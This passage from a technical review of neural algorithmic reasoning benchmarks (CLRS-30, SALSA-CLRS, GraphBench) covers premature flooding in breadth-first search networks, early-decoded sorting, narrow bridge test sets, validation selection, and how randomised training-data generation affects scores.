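Nodes that the search has not yet influenced provide more direct evidence of drift. Information travels one link per step, so after ten steps nothing about the search can have reached a node twenty links from the source. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi supplied the correct mask at every step, so that earlier mistakes could not spread, and measured the network's "reached" score for such nodes. With a high degree input, the score kept rising anyway. With a typical input, the rise was at most a fifth as large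 in each of the six networks.

The healthy networks had not fully learned to ignore the degree either. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi raised the uniform input to between 2.2 and 2.9, five of the six they examined flooded on the chains. A perfect score on the original chains partly reflected a higher threshold for flooding.

### Which remedies worked

The table shows how many of 23 networks failed on the long chains after each change. Every change except holding the degree input constant required training new networks.

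| Change | Networks that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Degree input held constant at test time | 0 |
| No degree input in training | 0 |
| 200 chains of eight cliques added to training | 0 |
| 2,000 chains of four cliques added to training | 0 |
| 2,000 deep, sparse grids added to training | 1 |
| Hidden state discarded after every step | 0 |
| Each step trained separately | 0 |
| Random initial hidden states | 1 |
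| Extra training loss from random starting steps | 5 |

Adding the four-clique chains to the training set removed every flood, even though they take at most seven steps to search and so are no deeper than the original training graphs. The original set's lack of dense graphs had therefore mattered more than its lack of long searches. This surprised Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, who had thought the chains would more likely leave the flood rate unchanged.

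The evidence for training each step separately needs more caution. Ordinary training traces each error back through all earlier steps, so it can shape how the hidden state develops over time. Training steps separately cuts this link, so an error at one step changes the weights only through that step's computation. None of the 23 networks trained this way flooded, compared with six under ordinary training. The p-value for that difference is 0.031, but it rises to 0.16 after correcting for the study's eight main comparisons, so the difference could be chance. The apparent benefit also didn't carry over reliably to other designs. Among networks that summed over neighbours instead of averaging and had no degree input, 10 failed with separate steps and 15 with ordinary training, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

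### Floods in the benchmark's own models

SALSA-CLRS includes three graph networks, GIN, PGN and RecGNN. These networks receive no degree input and take the maximum over neighbours, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi expected at most one network of each kind to flood. They trained about ten of each with the benchmark's code and kept those that made almost no timing errors on sixteen-node graphs. On the long chains, three of the seven GIN networks, one of the ten PGN networks and none of the eight RecGNN networks flooded.

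Each of these four networks flooded at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, so a high degree can't be the trigger here. On the largest graphs of both kinds, the median first early mark came at about steps 18, 39 and 94 for the three GIN networks and at step 28 for the PGN network. The fixed timing looks like counting, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not examine the hidden states of these networks, so the mechanism is unknown. They also checked the fit of these networks less strictly than that of their own six, for which they verified every training hint.

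Another variant of their own network failed differently. When they replaced its gated update with one that adds each message to the old state and normalises the result, all 23 networks failed on the long chains. In the examples they examined from ordinary training, the floods began at step two or three and persisted despite regular resets of the hidden state.

The study covers only breadth-first search, and the flood rate of 6 in 23 comes from one network design and one training budget, so it may differ elsewhere. But the six networks are strong evidence that matching every hint doesn't guarantee the right rule, because a single network that matches every hint and then fails is enough to show this.

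### Sorted lists before the algorithm finishes

The breadth-first networks got the hints right but the answers wrong. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe a network that often reached the right answer despite wrong hints. The table gives the step-by-step counts for the 64 lists on which they applied the CLRS baseline's output decoder early.

| Step | Lists already decoded as sorted | Lists the reference run has sorted |
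|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | not stated | 5 |
| 15 | not stated | 64 |

They call this rush-to-output behaviour and regard it as shortcut learning. During training, the error on final outputs fell quickly while the error on hints hardly changed. But the training curves cover only 1,000 steps, and Veličković and colleagues trained their baselines for 10,000, so the network might have learned the hints better with more time.

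A longer experiment gives some support to both possibilities. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained insertion-sort networks for up to 10,000 steps and tracked their predictions on lists of 64 elements. With hints, the intermediate predictions kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, but the network had not properly learned how the intermediate pointers relate to the final ones. Without hints, almost all the pointers settled in the first few steps.

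The task itself makes early answers possible. Each element's predecessor in sorted order is the largest element smaller than it. Because the baseline takes the maximum over messages from all nodes, one round of messages could in principle find every predecessor's value at once. Some of the work may also happen in the decoder, since *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) notes that the decoding layers of CLRS networks perform a surprising amount of computation. An early decode therefore shows that the information needed for the answer is present, but not that the network has already sorted the list.

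### Is a faster correct method a failure?

A network that sorts in four steps doesn't execute the algorithm faithfully, but it fails at sorting only if its method gives wrong results on some lists. Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran their test only on lists of length sixteen, the training length, so it doesn't show whether this network's method also works on longer lists.

There is a good reason to expect graph networks to prefer parallel methods. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, compare the number of operations in an algorithm with the number a network has room for. If a sequential algorithm needs C operations and performs one per step, a network with n nodes must run for C steps and updates all n nodes each time. The useful share of its work is

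C / (n × C) = 1/n

For 64 nodes, this is less than 2%. In the remaining updates, the network has to learn to leave nodes unchanged, and it can get any of these updates wrong.

Engelmayer and colleagues trained networks on hints from different algorithms for the same task. Bubble sort compares one pair of neighbouring elements at a time, while odd-even transposition sort compares many separate pairs at once and needs at most n rounds to sort n elements. On lists of 64 elements, all four networks they tried scored higher when trained on odd-even transposition sort. The message-passing network's score rose from 34.5% to 52.4%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs per network and results varied widely between runs.

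Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared training with and without hints on four sorting algorithms. All four tasks have the same inputs and correct outputs, so differences between them come from the hints and the number of steps. The scores are the share of correct pointers on lists of 64 elements.

| Training method | Insertion sort | Bubble sort | Quicksort | Heapsort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 75.3% | 79.9% | 70.5% | 32.1% |
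| No hints | 77.3% | 81.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% |
| Hint-ReLIC | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| Improved training without hints | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| The same, with paired lists | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Standard hints did not raise the score on any of the four, and they more than halved it on heapsort. Heapsort arranges the elements in a tree-like structure before sorting them, and its hints require the network to track that structure as well as the order.

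The best method, from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, used no hints. They removed the position scalars, which sorting doesn't need, and fed the network's unsupervised intermediate results back into its next step. They also trained the network to represent two lists similarly at every step if their elements have the same relative order, as in [0.2, 0.9, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.7, 0.3]. Any method that sorts by comparing elements must treat such lists alike, so this training restricts the network without prescribing a particular algorithm.

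Even the best score corresponds to almost one wrong pointer per 64-element list on average, so by a strict standard this network has not learned to sort either, though its speed isn't the reason. The sorting evidence suggests that departing from the reference steps can improve results on longer lists, and that following them badly can make results worse.

This does not hold for every algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's improved training without hints beat the standard hint-trained baseline on 14 of 18 tasks, but the baseline did better on depth-first search, Floyd–Warshall, Bellman–Ford and Prim's algorithm, by at most about five points.

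Saldyt and Kambhampati found the opposite on depth-first search. The graph attention networks they tested scored poorly on larger problems, with 16.5% without hints and 11.8% with them. On breadth-first search, the networks scored 98.7% without hints and 94.8% with them, although some of the runs with hints used different training settings. Networks trained with hints predicted the hints well only in the early steps, and networks that followed the reference more closely were not reliably more accurate.

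Saldyt and Kambhampati also calculated weights that make a slightly modified network run breadth-first search or Bellman–Ford exactly, to check that the architecture wasn't the obstacle. Exact solutions exist for these two algorithms, but training usually doesn't find them.

### What hints can and cannot guarantee

Hints would guarantee a correct run of any length under three strong conditions: the network's next state depends only on the problem and the current hint, the hint contains everything the algorithm needs, and the network gives the right next hint in every possible situation. The first state is correct, so the second must be too, and so on to the end.

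Real training does not meet these conditions, because a finite training set covers only some situations and most networks also carry a hidden state that the hints don't fully determine. In the flooding networks, the mask could be correct while the hidden state was already drifting towards an error.

Removing the hidden state solves only part of the problem. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi discarded it after every step, all 23 networks solved the deep mazes and chains. But on the benchmark's dense 800-node graphs, the networks got only 69% of nodes right on average, probably because they still received the degree as an input.

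Hints can also omit information that the network needs. Mylonas and Spyropoulos supervised every node's state and value in their discrete sorting model, but it could not sort even sixteen elements until they added a training signal for the end of each insertion.

Hints become more useful if they also show which changes to an input should not affect the algorithm's next step. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) observed that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many different inputs. When bubble sort compares two elements, for instance, the rest of the list is irrelevant. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, uses the hints to construct such inputs and trains the network to predict the same next step for all of them. This accounts for the large gains in the sorting table, where heapsort rises from 32.1% with standard hints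 to 95.2%. Unlike ordinary hint training, Hint-ReLIC constrains the network's predictions on elements and list sizes that were not in the original training examples.

A mathematical guarantee needs control over what happens between training examples. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* gives sufficient conditions for one. Let f* be the correct function and f the learned one, and suppose that every possible input x lies within a distance r of some training example xᵢ. If f changes by at most B per unit of distance and f* by at most B*, then

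|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ B × r + |f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| + B* × r

The middle term is the error on a training example, which ordinary training makes small. Choosing training examples that cover the whole input space makes r small. The training loss controls B by penalizing the network when a computable upper limit on its sensitivity exceeds the limit for the correct function. If all these terms are small, the error is small on every input, including graphs much larger than any in training.

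Fitting hints on random graphs controls only the middle term. A network can fit those hints with zero error and still produce outputs that change sharply just outside the training data, as the flooding networks did when the degree input rose.

The guarantee also requires a suitable measure of distance under which the correct function changes gradually. The length of a shortest path plausibly meets this requirement, because it changes little when edge weights change a little. The requirement is much harder to satisfy for the pointers of depth-first search, because removing one node from a ring can reverse nearly all of them.

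## How can a narrow test set hide the failure?

A wrong rule can pass a test on larger problems if the test graphs lack the cases on which it fails. Mahdavi and colleagues found an example in the bridges task of CLRS-30, in which a network has to mark every bridge, an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. On test graphs four times the training size, the original message-passing baseline scored 72.69%. Mahdavi and colleagues' hybrid network, which averages the results of two processors after every step, scored 98.69%. One processor passes messages between nodes, and the other uses attention to pass information between edges that share a node.

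The task looked almost solved. But when Mahdavi and colleagues examined the test graphs, they found that the bridges mostly lay in chains of nodes branching off a larger connected part. They therefore built a stricter test from pairs of graphs:

1. Generate two random graphs, called communities, and join them with one randomly chosen edge. This edge is a bridge.
2. Copy the result and add a second random edge between the communities. The first edge is no longer a bridge, because there is now another way across.

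The network gets a pair right only if it marks the first edge as a bridge in the original and leaves it unmarked in the copy. Mahdavi and colleagues ignored other bridges inside the communities because most might be trivial to find. The hybrid network got seven of 1,000 pairs right.

| Strategy | Original graph | Copy with the second edge | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mark the edge | Right | Wrong | 0% |
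| Never mark the edge | Wrong | Right | 0% |
| Guess | Right half the time | Right half the time | 25% |
| Check for another way across | Right | Right | 100% |

Random guessing would get about 250 pairs right and almost never fewer than 200. The network scored far lower, which suggests that it consistently ignored the second edge and so gave the same answer for both graphs in a pair. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, it failed to detect the bridge between the communities, so its usual answer was apparently "not a bridge". If they had scored each graph separately, it would have been right half the time, the same score as guessing.

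### A cheap rule for finding bridges

One simple procedure finds every bridge in a chain. It picks a node with only one neighbour, marks the edge between them, removes the node, and repeats until no such node remains. Suppose A, B and C form a triangle and a chain runs from C to D to E. The procedure marks D–E and removes E, then marks C–D and removes D. Both edges are bridges, and the triangle has none.

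Suppose that a single edge C–D joins the triangle A, B, C to a second triangle D, E, F. Every node has at least two neighbours, so the procedure marks nothing and misses the bridge C–D. If we add an edge between A and F, C–D is no longer a bridge, and marking nothing is correct. The procedure therefore scores 100% on chains and 0% on pairs of communities.

Mahdavi and colleagues did not determine which rule their network had learned, but their results are consistent with a rule of this kind. To recognise a bridge between communities, a network must confirm that no other route connects them, which can depend on distant edges.

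The experiment tested a single network. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how large or dense the communities were, so unfamiliar sizes or densities could explain some of the errors. But the pairs are valid inputs to the bridges task, so a network that fails on nearly all of them has not learned the procedure.

### Where the chains come from

The test set's chains are surprising, given the published settings. With the edge probability of 0.2 that Ibarz and colleagues report for this task, a sixteen-node graph has on average 2.1 nodes with a single neighbour, each attached by a bridge. At 64 nodes, the average is

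64 × 63 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶² ≈ 0.0008

so a set of 32 test graphs would probably contain no bridges of this kind. Other bridges are rarer still.

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account of the CLRS-30 generator, in which it picks a number from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then squares it to get p. This means p can be 0.04, at which a 64-node graph has about 13 nodes with a single neighbour. Such sparse graphs would produce the chains, but Mahdavi and colleagues describe p as fixed and do not explain how the bridges arose, so the origin of the chains remains unclear.

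Drawing more test graphs from the same generator would not help much. A graph of two communities joined by a single link has many edges within each community and only one between them, whereas an Erdős–Rényi generator uses the same edge probability for every pair of nodes. In ER(64, 0.2), the expected number of bridges that split the graph into two equal halves is about 10⁻⁷⁹.

The scoring could also hide the failure even if a few such bridges occurred. CLRS-30 scores this task by F1, which counts both missed bridges and edges wrongly marked as bridges:

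F1 = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + wrong marks + missed bridges)

A network that finds twenty bridges in chains, misses one between communities and makes no other errors scores 40/41, or 97.6%.

### Choosing between networks with perfect validation scores

Researchers usually train several networks and keep the one with the best validation score, but many networks score 100% on CLRS-30's validation set, so the score can't be used to choose between them. The table shows how four designs by Mahdavi and colleagues performed on bridges and articulation points. The weighted hybrid learns how much of each processor's result to use.

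| Network | Articulation points, validation | Articulation points, test | Bridges, validation | Bridges, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between nodes | 100.00% | 88.92% | 99.08% | 89.17% |
| Attention between edges | 100.00% | 69.59% | 100.00% | 85.22% |
| Averaged hybrid | 100.00% | 78.58% | 100.00% | 98.69% |
| Weighted hybrid | 100.00% | 80.70% | 100.00% | 82.57% |

On articulation points, the validation scores are identical, so a researcher using them could only choose a design at random, with an expected test score of 79%, compared with 89% for the best design. On bridges, the network with the lowest validation score had the second-highest test score. The validation score doesn't help choose between runs of the same design either. All three runs of the weighted hybrid scored 100% on the validation graphs for bridges, but their test scores had a standard deviation of 17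 points.

The same problem affects when to stop training. In one run on bridges, test accuracy rose from around 30% to above 90% after validation accuracy was already almost perfect. Stopping at the first near-perfect validation score would have produced a much worse model. Mahdavi and colleagues avoided early stopping and kept the latest of the versions that tied for the highest validation score.

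This behaviour differs from what researchers have found in image classification, where accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images often rises together, roughly along a straight line. Mahdavi and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in networks trained on matrix chain order. They took the weights of two trained networks, A and C, and formed mixtures of them:

mixture = (1 − α) × weights of C + α × weights of A

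As α increases from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from C to A. Validation accuracy was not a useful guide to test accuracy along this path, because the two showed no positive correlation and tended to move in opposite directions over the first half. On another task, the highest test accuracy along one path coincided with the lowest validation accuracy.

A network with a perfect score on 32 validation graphs could still fail on up to 9% of graphs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding more graphs of the same size would reduce only this uncertainty. Validating on larger graphs would reveal differences between the networks in the table. But if the larger graphs came from the same generator as the test set, the researcher would probably choose the averaged hybrid for bridges, which failed on the pairs of communities.

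### Three families of graphs in SALSA-CLRS

Minder and colleagues designed SALSA-CLRS to test networks on both larger and more varied graphs. Large graphs were impractical in CLRS-30 because it stores information about every pair of nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. A dataset of 1,000 graphs with 1,600 nodes each did not fit on a machine with 64 GB of memory. SALSA-CLRS stores only the edges that exist, so the researchers could run a network on 32,768 nodes with less than 8 GB of graphics memory.

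This format restricts the choice of algorithms because output pointers must follow the graph's edges. SALSA-CLRS includes four tasks from CLRS-30 (breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest paths and Prim's algorithm) and two from distributed computing. *MINAR* (2026), a study of how these networks work internally, later added bridges, articulation points and Bellman–Ford to the framework.

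The training set has 10,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs with 4 to 16 nodes. The fifteen test sets combine five sizes, from 16 to 1,600 nodes, with three families:

- **Erdős–Rényi graphs** have an edge probability of p = c × ln(n)/n, which keeps them sparse but almost always connected. Minder and colleagues give c as a random number between 1 and 2, while Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi report a range of 1 to 3 in the benchmark's configuration.
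- **Watts–Strogatz graphs** start as a ring in which each node has links to its 4, 6 or 8 nearest nodes. The generator then redirects between 5% and 20% of the edges to random nodes, which creates shortcuts across the ring.
- **Delaunay graphs** connect random points in a plane to form a mesh of triangles. Each node has fewer than six neighbours on average, and there are no long-distance links.

The table shows the results of the GIN baseline on breadth-first search, averaged over five runs without hints.

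| Nodes | Erdős–Rényi, nodes correct | Erdős–Rényi, whole graphs correct | Watts–Strogatz, nodes correct | Watts–Strogatz, whole graphs correct | Delaunay, nodes correct | Delaunay, whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| 80 | 99.6% | 84.3% | 92.9% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| 160 | 99.3% | 57.5% | 86.7% | 0.2% | 84.6% | 0.7% |
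| 800 | 98.0% | 2.2% | 70.4% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,600 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 75.3% | 0.0% | 45.9% | 0.0% |

GIN's node accuracy fell sharply only when the test graphs differed from the training graphs in both size and family. Changing the family at 16 nodes, the largest training size, made almost no difference. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the family used in training, increasing the size a hundredfold to 1,600 nodes lowered accuracy by two points, to 98.0%. On Delaunay graphs of that size, GIN got 45.9% of nodes right.

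The length of the search probably explains the drop. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi drew new graphs from the benchmark's generator and measured the distance from the starting node to the farthest one. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, it rose from 2.6 steps at 16 nodes to only 4.1 at 800, so these test graphs require only slightly longer searches than the training graphs. In Delaunay graphs, it rose from 3.3 to 16.6. Density is a poor explanation because large Delaunay graphs are less dense than large Erdős–Rényi graphs and closer in density to the training graphs.

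The effect of search length is even clearer in one of the distributed computing tasks, because its answer is the distance to the farthest node. On 800-node graphs, the pointer graph network gave the right answer for every Erdős–Rényi graph and for no Delaunay graph. Distances of about four steps are common in the shallow training graphs, while distances above eight hardly occur. A network could therefore do well on large Erdős–Rényi graphs without predicting a number outside its training range. But the same network's score on Erdős–Rényi graphs fell to 64.6% at 1,600 nodes, so length is not the only difficulty.

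#### Which family is harder

Delaunay graphs are not harder for every task or network. On depth-first search at 1,600 nodes, the pointer graph network got 35.4% of nodes right on Delaunay graphs and 25.8% on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

On breadth-first search, GIN struggles on graphs that need long searches, while Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's network with the degree input struggles on graphs whose nodes have many neighbours. At 800 nodes, the second network solved every Delaunay graph in all 23 runs but got only 58% of nodes right on Erdős–Rényi graphs. The two networks represent the task differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a benchmark with only one of these graph families would make one of the networks look nearly perfect.

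Even all fifteen sets together leave gaps, because none combines long searches with high density, the combination that exposed the premature floods in Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's own network. The floods in the benchmark's models began at step 18 or later, and only the 1,600-node Delaunay set has searches that always run longer than that. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi examined 200 graphs from this set, and one GIN network that had fitted the sixteen-node graphs flooded on 199 of them. The same network never marked a node too early on their 800-node Delaunay graphs.

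### When 98% of nodes are right and almost no graph is

GIN's node accuracy of 98.0% on the largest Erdős–Rényi graphs leaves an average of 32 wrong pointers in each graph. It solved only 0.1% of these graphs completely. If each node had the same independent chance e of being wrong, the share of graphs without any error would be

graph accuracy = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Node accuracy | 16 nodes | 64 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
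|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 72% | 27% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 85% |

With the same node accuracy, a network should therefore solve a much smaller share of large graphs completely. The formula is only approximate, because real errors are not independent and accuracy varies between runs. At 800 nodes, GIN solved 2.2% of the Erdős–Rényi graphs, far more than the formula predicts from its node accuracy. But the formula still shows why a network needs an extremely low error rate per node to solve large graphs completely.

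A method can also score well above zero on node accuracy without doing any search. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested a rule that points every node to its lowest-numbered neighbour. It got 24% of nodes right on 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs, 26% on Delaunay graphs of the same size, and more than half on mazes, but it solved no graph completely in any of these sets. GIN's 45.9% on the largest Delaunay graphs is therefore much closer to this rule's score than to a perfect one.

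Graph accuracy has its own drawbacks. A network scores zero whether it gets one pointer wrong in every graph or hundreds. The metric can also mark valid answers wrong. When several neighbours are equally close to the starting node, a pointer to any of them gives a shortest path, but the benchmark accepts only the one with the lowest number. Node accuracy penalises the other pointers too, but each counts as only one wrong node.

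Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi propose a third measure for a search whose result depends on timing. It is the largest distance up to which the network reaches at least 95% of the nodes at each distance in exactly the right step. This shows how far the search works before it goes wrong, and a pointer that is correct by chance cannot raise it.

Class imbalance can make node accuracy misleading even when graph size stays the same. In the second task from distributed computing, the network has to select nodes so that no two share an edge and no other node can be added. A correct solution leaves out most nodes, so a network can get many right by selecting very few. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, GIN's node accuracy was 82.2% at 16 nodes and 83.6% at 800, but its F1 score, which ignores nodes that are correctly left out, fell from 61.2% to 29.5%.

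The choice of measure also affects how good results on CLRS-30 look. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) compares models by graph accuracy on the benchmark's 64-node graphs, using estimates for some earlier models. On Prim's algorithm, three models scored 4.3% or less, while the original message-passing baseline had a node score of 69.08% on the same task.

### Later results and GraphBench

The low scores on SALSA-CLRS from 2023 are not a permanent limit. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's network made no breadth-first search errors on their test graphs when it ran without the degree input. They also note that a discrete model by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova reached 100% on Prim's algorithm at every size. That model processes discrete states and numerical values separately, using operations that closely follow those of the classical algorithm.

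In December 2025, Stoll and colleagues added a broader set of algorithm tasks in GraphBench. Their 21 datasets cover seven problems at three levels of difficulty:

| Answer required | Problems |
|---|---|
| A label for each node | Topological sorting, bipartite matching, maximum clique |
| A label for each edge | Bridges, minimum spanning tree, Steiner tree |
| One number for the graph | Maximum flow |

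Maximum clique and Steiner tree are NP-hard, and CLRS-30 excluded NP-hard problems. Models learn to predict the final solution, without a trajectory to imitate. In every dataset, the test graphs are larger than the training graphs, and the generator draws them from a different distribution. The graph network and transformer baselines did well, but Stoll and colleagues report that extrapolation to new sizes and distributions was "not perfectly achieved".

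Changing both the size and the distribution makes it harder for a rule that fits one generator to pass. But a low score alone then doesn't show which change caused the errors. Mahdavi and colleagues could separate the effects of size and degree only because they also tested each change alone.

GraphBench scores its yes-or-no tasks, such as bridges, by F1. A wider range of graphs makes difficult bridges more likely, but if they are rare, a network can still miss them and score well. Paired graphs avoid this problem because each pair tests one decision, and easy cases elsewhere in the graph cannot raise the score. But someone has to suspect a particular shortcut before building such a test, and Mahdavi and colleagues did so only after looking at the graphs on which their network had scored 98.69%.

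## How much does randomised online generation improve results?

Ibarz and colleagues left the CLRS-30 test unchanged but replaced the stored training set with a generator that draws new problems throughout training and varies the settings that the original set kept constant. Their network beat the best earlier average by more than 20 points. However, they also changed the network and how they trained it, so it is hard to tell how much the new data contributed.

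### The generator, step by step

To make one training problem, the generator does the following:

1. Draw a problem size n. For string matching, n is always 20.
2. Draw an edge probability p.
3. Draw the other inputs, such as the elements of a list or the starting node of a search.
4. For a graph algorithm, join each pair of nodes with probability p.
5. For string matching, draw a pattern length m. The first n − m nodes hold the text and the last m hold the pattern.
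6. Run the algorithm and record the inputs, hints and output as a trajectory.

After the network trains on a trajectory, the generator discards it and draws new problems. The original benchmark also ran the algorithm on randomly drawn inputs, but it kept n, p and m fixed.

| Setting | Original training set | Randomised generator | Shortcut it should block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 16 | 4, 7, 11, 13 or 16 | Rules that work for only one size or spacing of positions |
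| Edge probability, most graph algorithms | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 | Rules that depend on the usual number of neighbours |
| Edge probability for articulation points, bridges and Kruskal | 0.2 | Half of the values above | The same |
| Pattern length | 4 | 1 to 8 | Rules that look for the pattern at fixed nodes |
| Training problems per algorithm | 1,000 | 320,000 in a full run | Memorised answers and rules that fit the gaps in a small sample |

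These are the settings from the experiments. Ibarz and colleagues give wider ranges in their summary of the method: any size from 4 to 16, any edge probability from 0 to 1 (or to 0.5 for the three algorithms with sparser graphs), and patterns of up to ten characters. Their printed list of probabilities begins with "0,1", almost certainly a misprint for 0.1.

All 32 problems in a batch have the same size, and the batches cycle through five sizes. Over 10,000 batches, a network trains on 64,000 problems of each size, so only a fifth of its problems have sixteen nodes. The generator draws p separately for each graph from nine values that average 0.5, so the average density stays the same, but the graphs vary much more. Among sixteen-node graphs, the standard deviation of a node's degree rises from 1.9 to 4.2, and the share of disconnected graphs from one in 2,048 to about one in six.

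Even with randomised generation, string-matching problems always have twenty nodes in training, and their longest patterns are half as long as those in the test. The validation problems also keep the benchmark's original settings. Ibarz and colleagues selected the version of each network that scored best on these problems, so varying the training data did not make the validation score a better predictor of performance on larger problems.

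### One problem worked by hand

Suppose the algorithm is breadth-first search and the next size in the cycle is 7. The generator draws p = 0.3 and makes A the starting node. It gives the nodes A to G random positions in increasing order, such as 0.06, 0.19, 0.31, 0.48, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.90. Seven nodes form 21 pairs, so a graph with this p has 6.3 edges on average. This one has six: A–C, B–F, C–D, C–E, D–G and E–G. The search then runs as follows:

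| Step | Nodes reached | New pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | None; every node points to itself |
| 1 | A, C | C→A |
| 2 | A, C, D, E | D→C, E→C |
| 3 | A, C, D, E, G | G→D |

The search reaches D and E at the same step, and both link to G. G points to D because D has the lower position. The search never reaches B or F, so they still point to themselves at the end.

In this small graph, the search takes three steps and leaves some nodes unreached, both of which are uncommon in the original training set. A network that marked every node as reached after two steps would be wrong about B, F and G.

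The other 31 graphs in the batch also have seven nodes, but each has its own p. The graphs in the next batch each have eleven nodes. In string matching, one problem might have a three-character pattern at nodes 18 to 20, and another a seven-character pattern at nodes 14 to 20. In the original set, the pattern was always at nodes 17 to 20.

### Where the scores rose

Ibarz and colleagues reached an average of 74.14% over the benchmark's eight families of algorithms, up from the previous best of 50.84%, from the pointer graph network tested by Veličković and colleagues. If each of the thirty algorithms counts equally, the average rose from 52.31% to 75.98%. The table shows the change in each family and which settings the generator varied for it. Every family also had fresh problems and random positions.

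| Family | Pointer graph network, 2022 | Ibarz and colleagues | Gain in points | Other settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 2.04% | 49.09% | 47.05 | Pattern length |
| Sorting | 15.45% | 60.37% | 44.92 | Size |
| Geometry | 61.19% | 94.09% | 32.90 | Size |
| Graphs | 60.25% | 81.41% | 21.16 | Size, edge probability |
| Greedy methods | 75.84% | 91.21% | 15.37 | Size |
| Dynamic programming | 70.58% | 81.99% | 11.41 | Size |
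| Divide and conquer | 65.23% | 76.36% | 11.13 | Size |
| Searching | 56.11% | 58.61% | 2.50 | Size |

The strings and sorting families account for almost half of the rise in the family average, although they contain only six of the thirty algorithms. Varying the edge probability cannot have helped with sorting, since the generator draws no random edges for a list. Sorting is the only family in which the new network did not set a record, because a memory network, one of the original baselines, had already averaged 71.53%. On quickselect, which finds the k-th smallest element of a list, the new network scored 0.47%, lower than all three earlier networks in the comparison.

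Several changes outside the generator could also have raised the scores. Ibarz and colleagues stopped giving the network true hints during training and turned the hints that never change into inputs. They also fed predicted hints back as probabilities instead of rounding them, so that gradients could pass through them. For sorting, they added a decoder that repeatedly rescales the table of pointer scores until each row and column sums to 1. This pushes the network towards a valid ordering, in which no two elements have the same predecessor.

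The processor also gained a gate that initially tends to leave a node's vector unchanged, which suits algorithms that update only a few nodes at a time. It gained messages over triplets of nodes too, which update the vector for a pair of nodes by considering every possible third node, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm checks for a shorter route through an intermediate point.

Results from an older processor, the pointer graph network, give a rough idea of how much the new processor mattered. When Ibarz and colleagues applied the same improvements to the older one, its family average rose from 50.84% to 69.31%. That increase of 18.47 points is about four fifths of the 23.30-point gain. They don't say whether these improvements included the gate and the triplet messages, so the share due to data and training could be smaller. The 18.47 points also combine the effects of the generator, the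 random positions, the new decoder and the changes to the hints.

### The effect of teacher forcing

Ibarz and colleagues also ran ablation experiments on a single processor trained on all thirty algorithms, removing one improvement after another to see how far the scores fell. Bringing back teacher forcing, which gave the original baselines true hints for about half of their training steps, had the largest effect.

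Insertion sort on sixteen elements takes fifteen steps. During training, the chance that such a baseline had to use its own predictions for fifteen steps in a row was (1/2)¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. In the test, it had to use them for all 63 insertions of a 64-element list. It was therefore almost never trained to continue from a long series of its own predictions. Teacher forcing adds this difference between training and testing, and varied problems do not remove it.

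Veličković and colleagues used teacher forcing because, without true hints, errors tended to grow without limit on algorithms with numerical hints. Ibarz and colleagues could remove it only after stabilising training in other ways, such as limiting the size of the gradients. Researchers therefore could not simply have removed it from the old baselines as a separate improvement.

In networks each trained on a single algorithm, teacher forcing considerably lowered scores on sorting and Kruskal's algorithm but raised them on the naive string matcher. Ibarz and colleagues had removed teacher forcing, so the string matcher's large improvement must have other causes, plausibly the varied pattern lengths and random positions.

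True hints do not harm every network. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete model used teacher forcing and still solved several CLRS-30 tasks perfectly. This is probably because the model chooses its states from a finite set, so a correct prediction is identical to the true hint and small errors cannot accumulate from step to step.

The ablations provide less evidence about the generator because Ibarz and colleagues fixed the sizes and the edge probabilities together when they trained networks without varied data. They also plot the results without stating how many points the varied data added.

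### A separate accounting

Mahdavi and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, in networks trained without hints, and reported the average over 24 tasks after each:

| Stage | Average score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.93% | |
| 100,000 stored training problems instead of 1,000 | 69.23% | 8.30 |
| Random positions for half of the training graphs | 71.11% | 1.88 |
| Hybrid of two processors | 74.33% | 3.22 |

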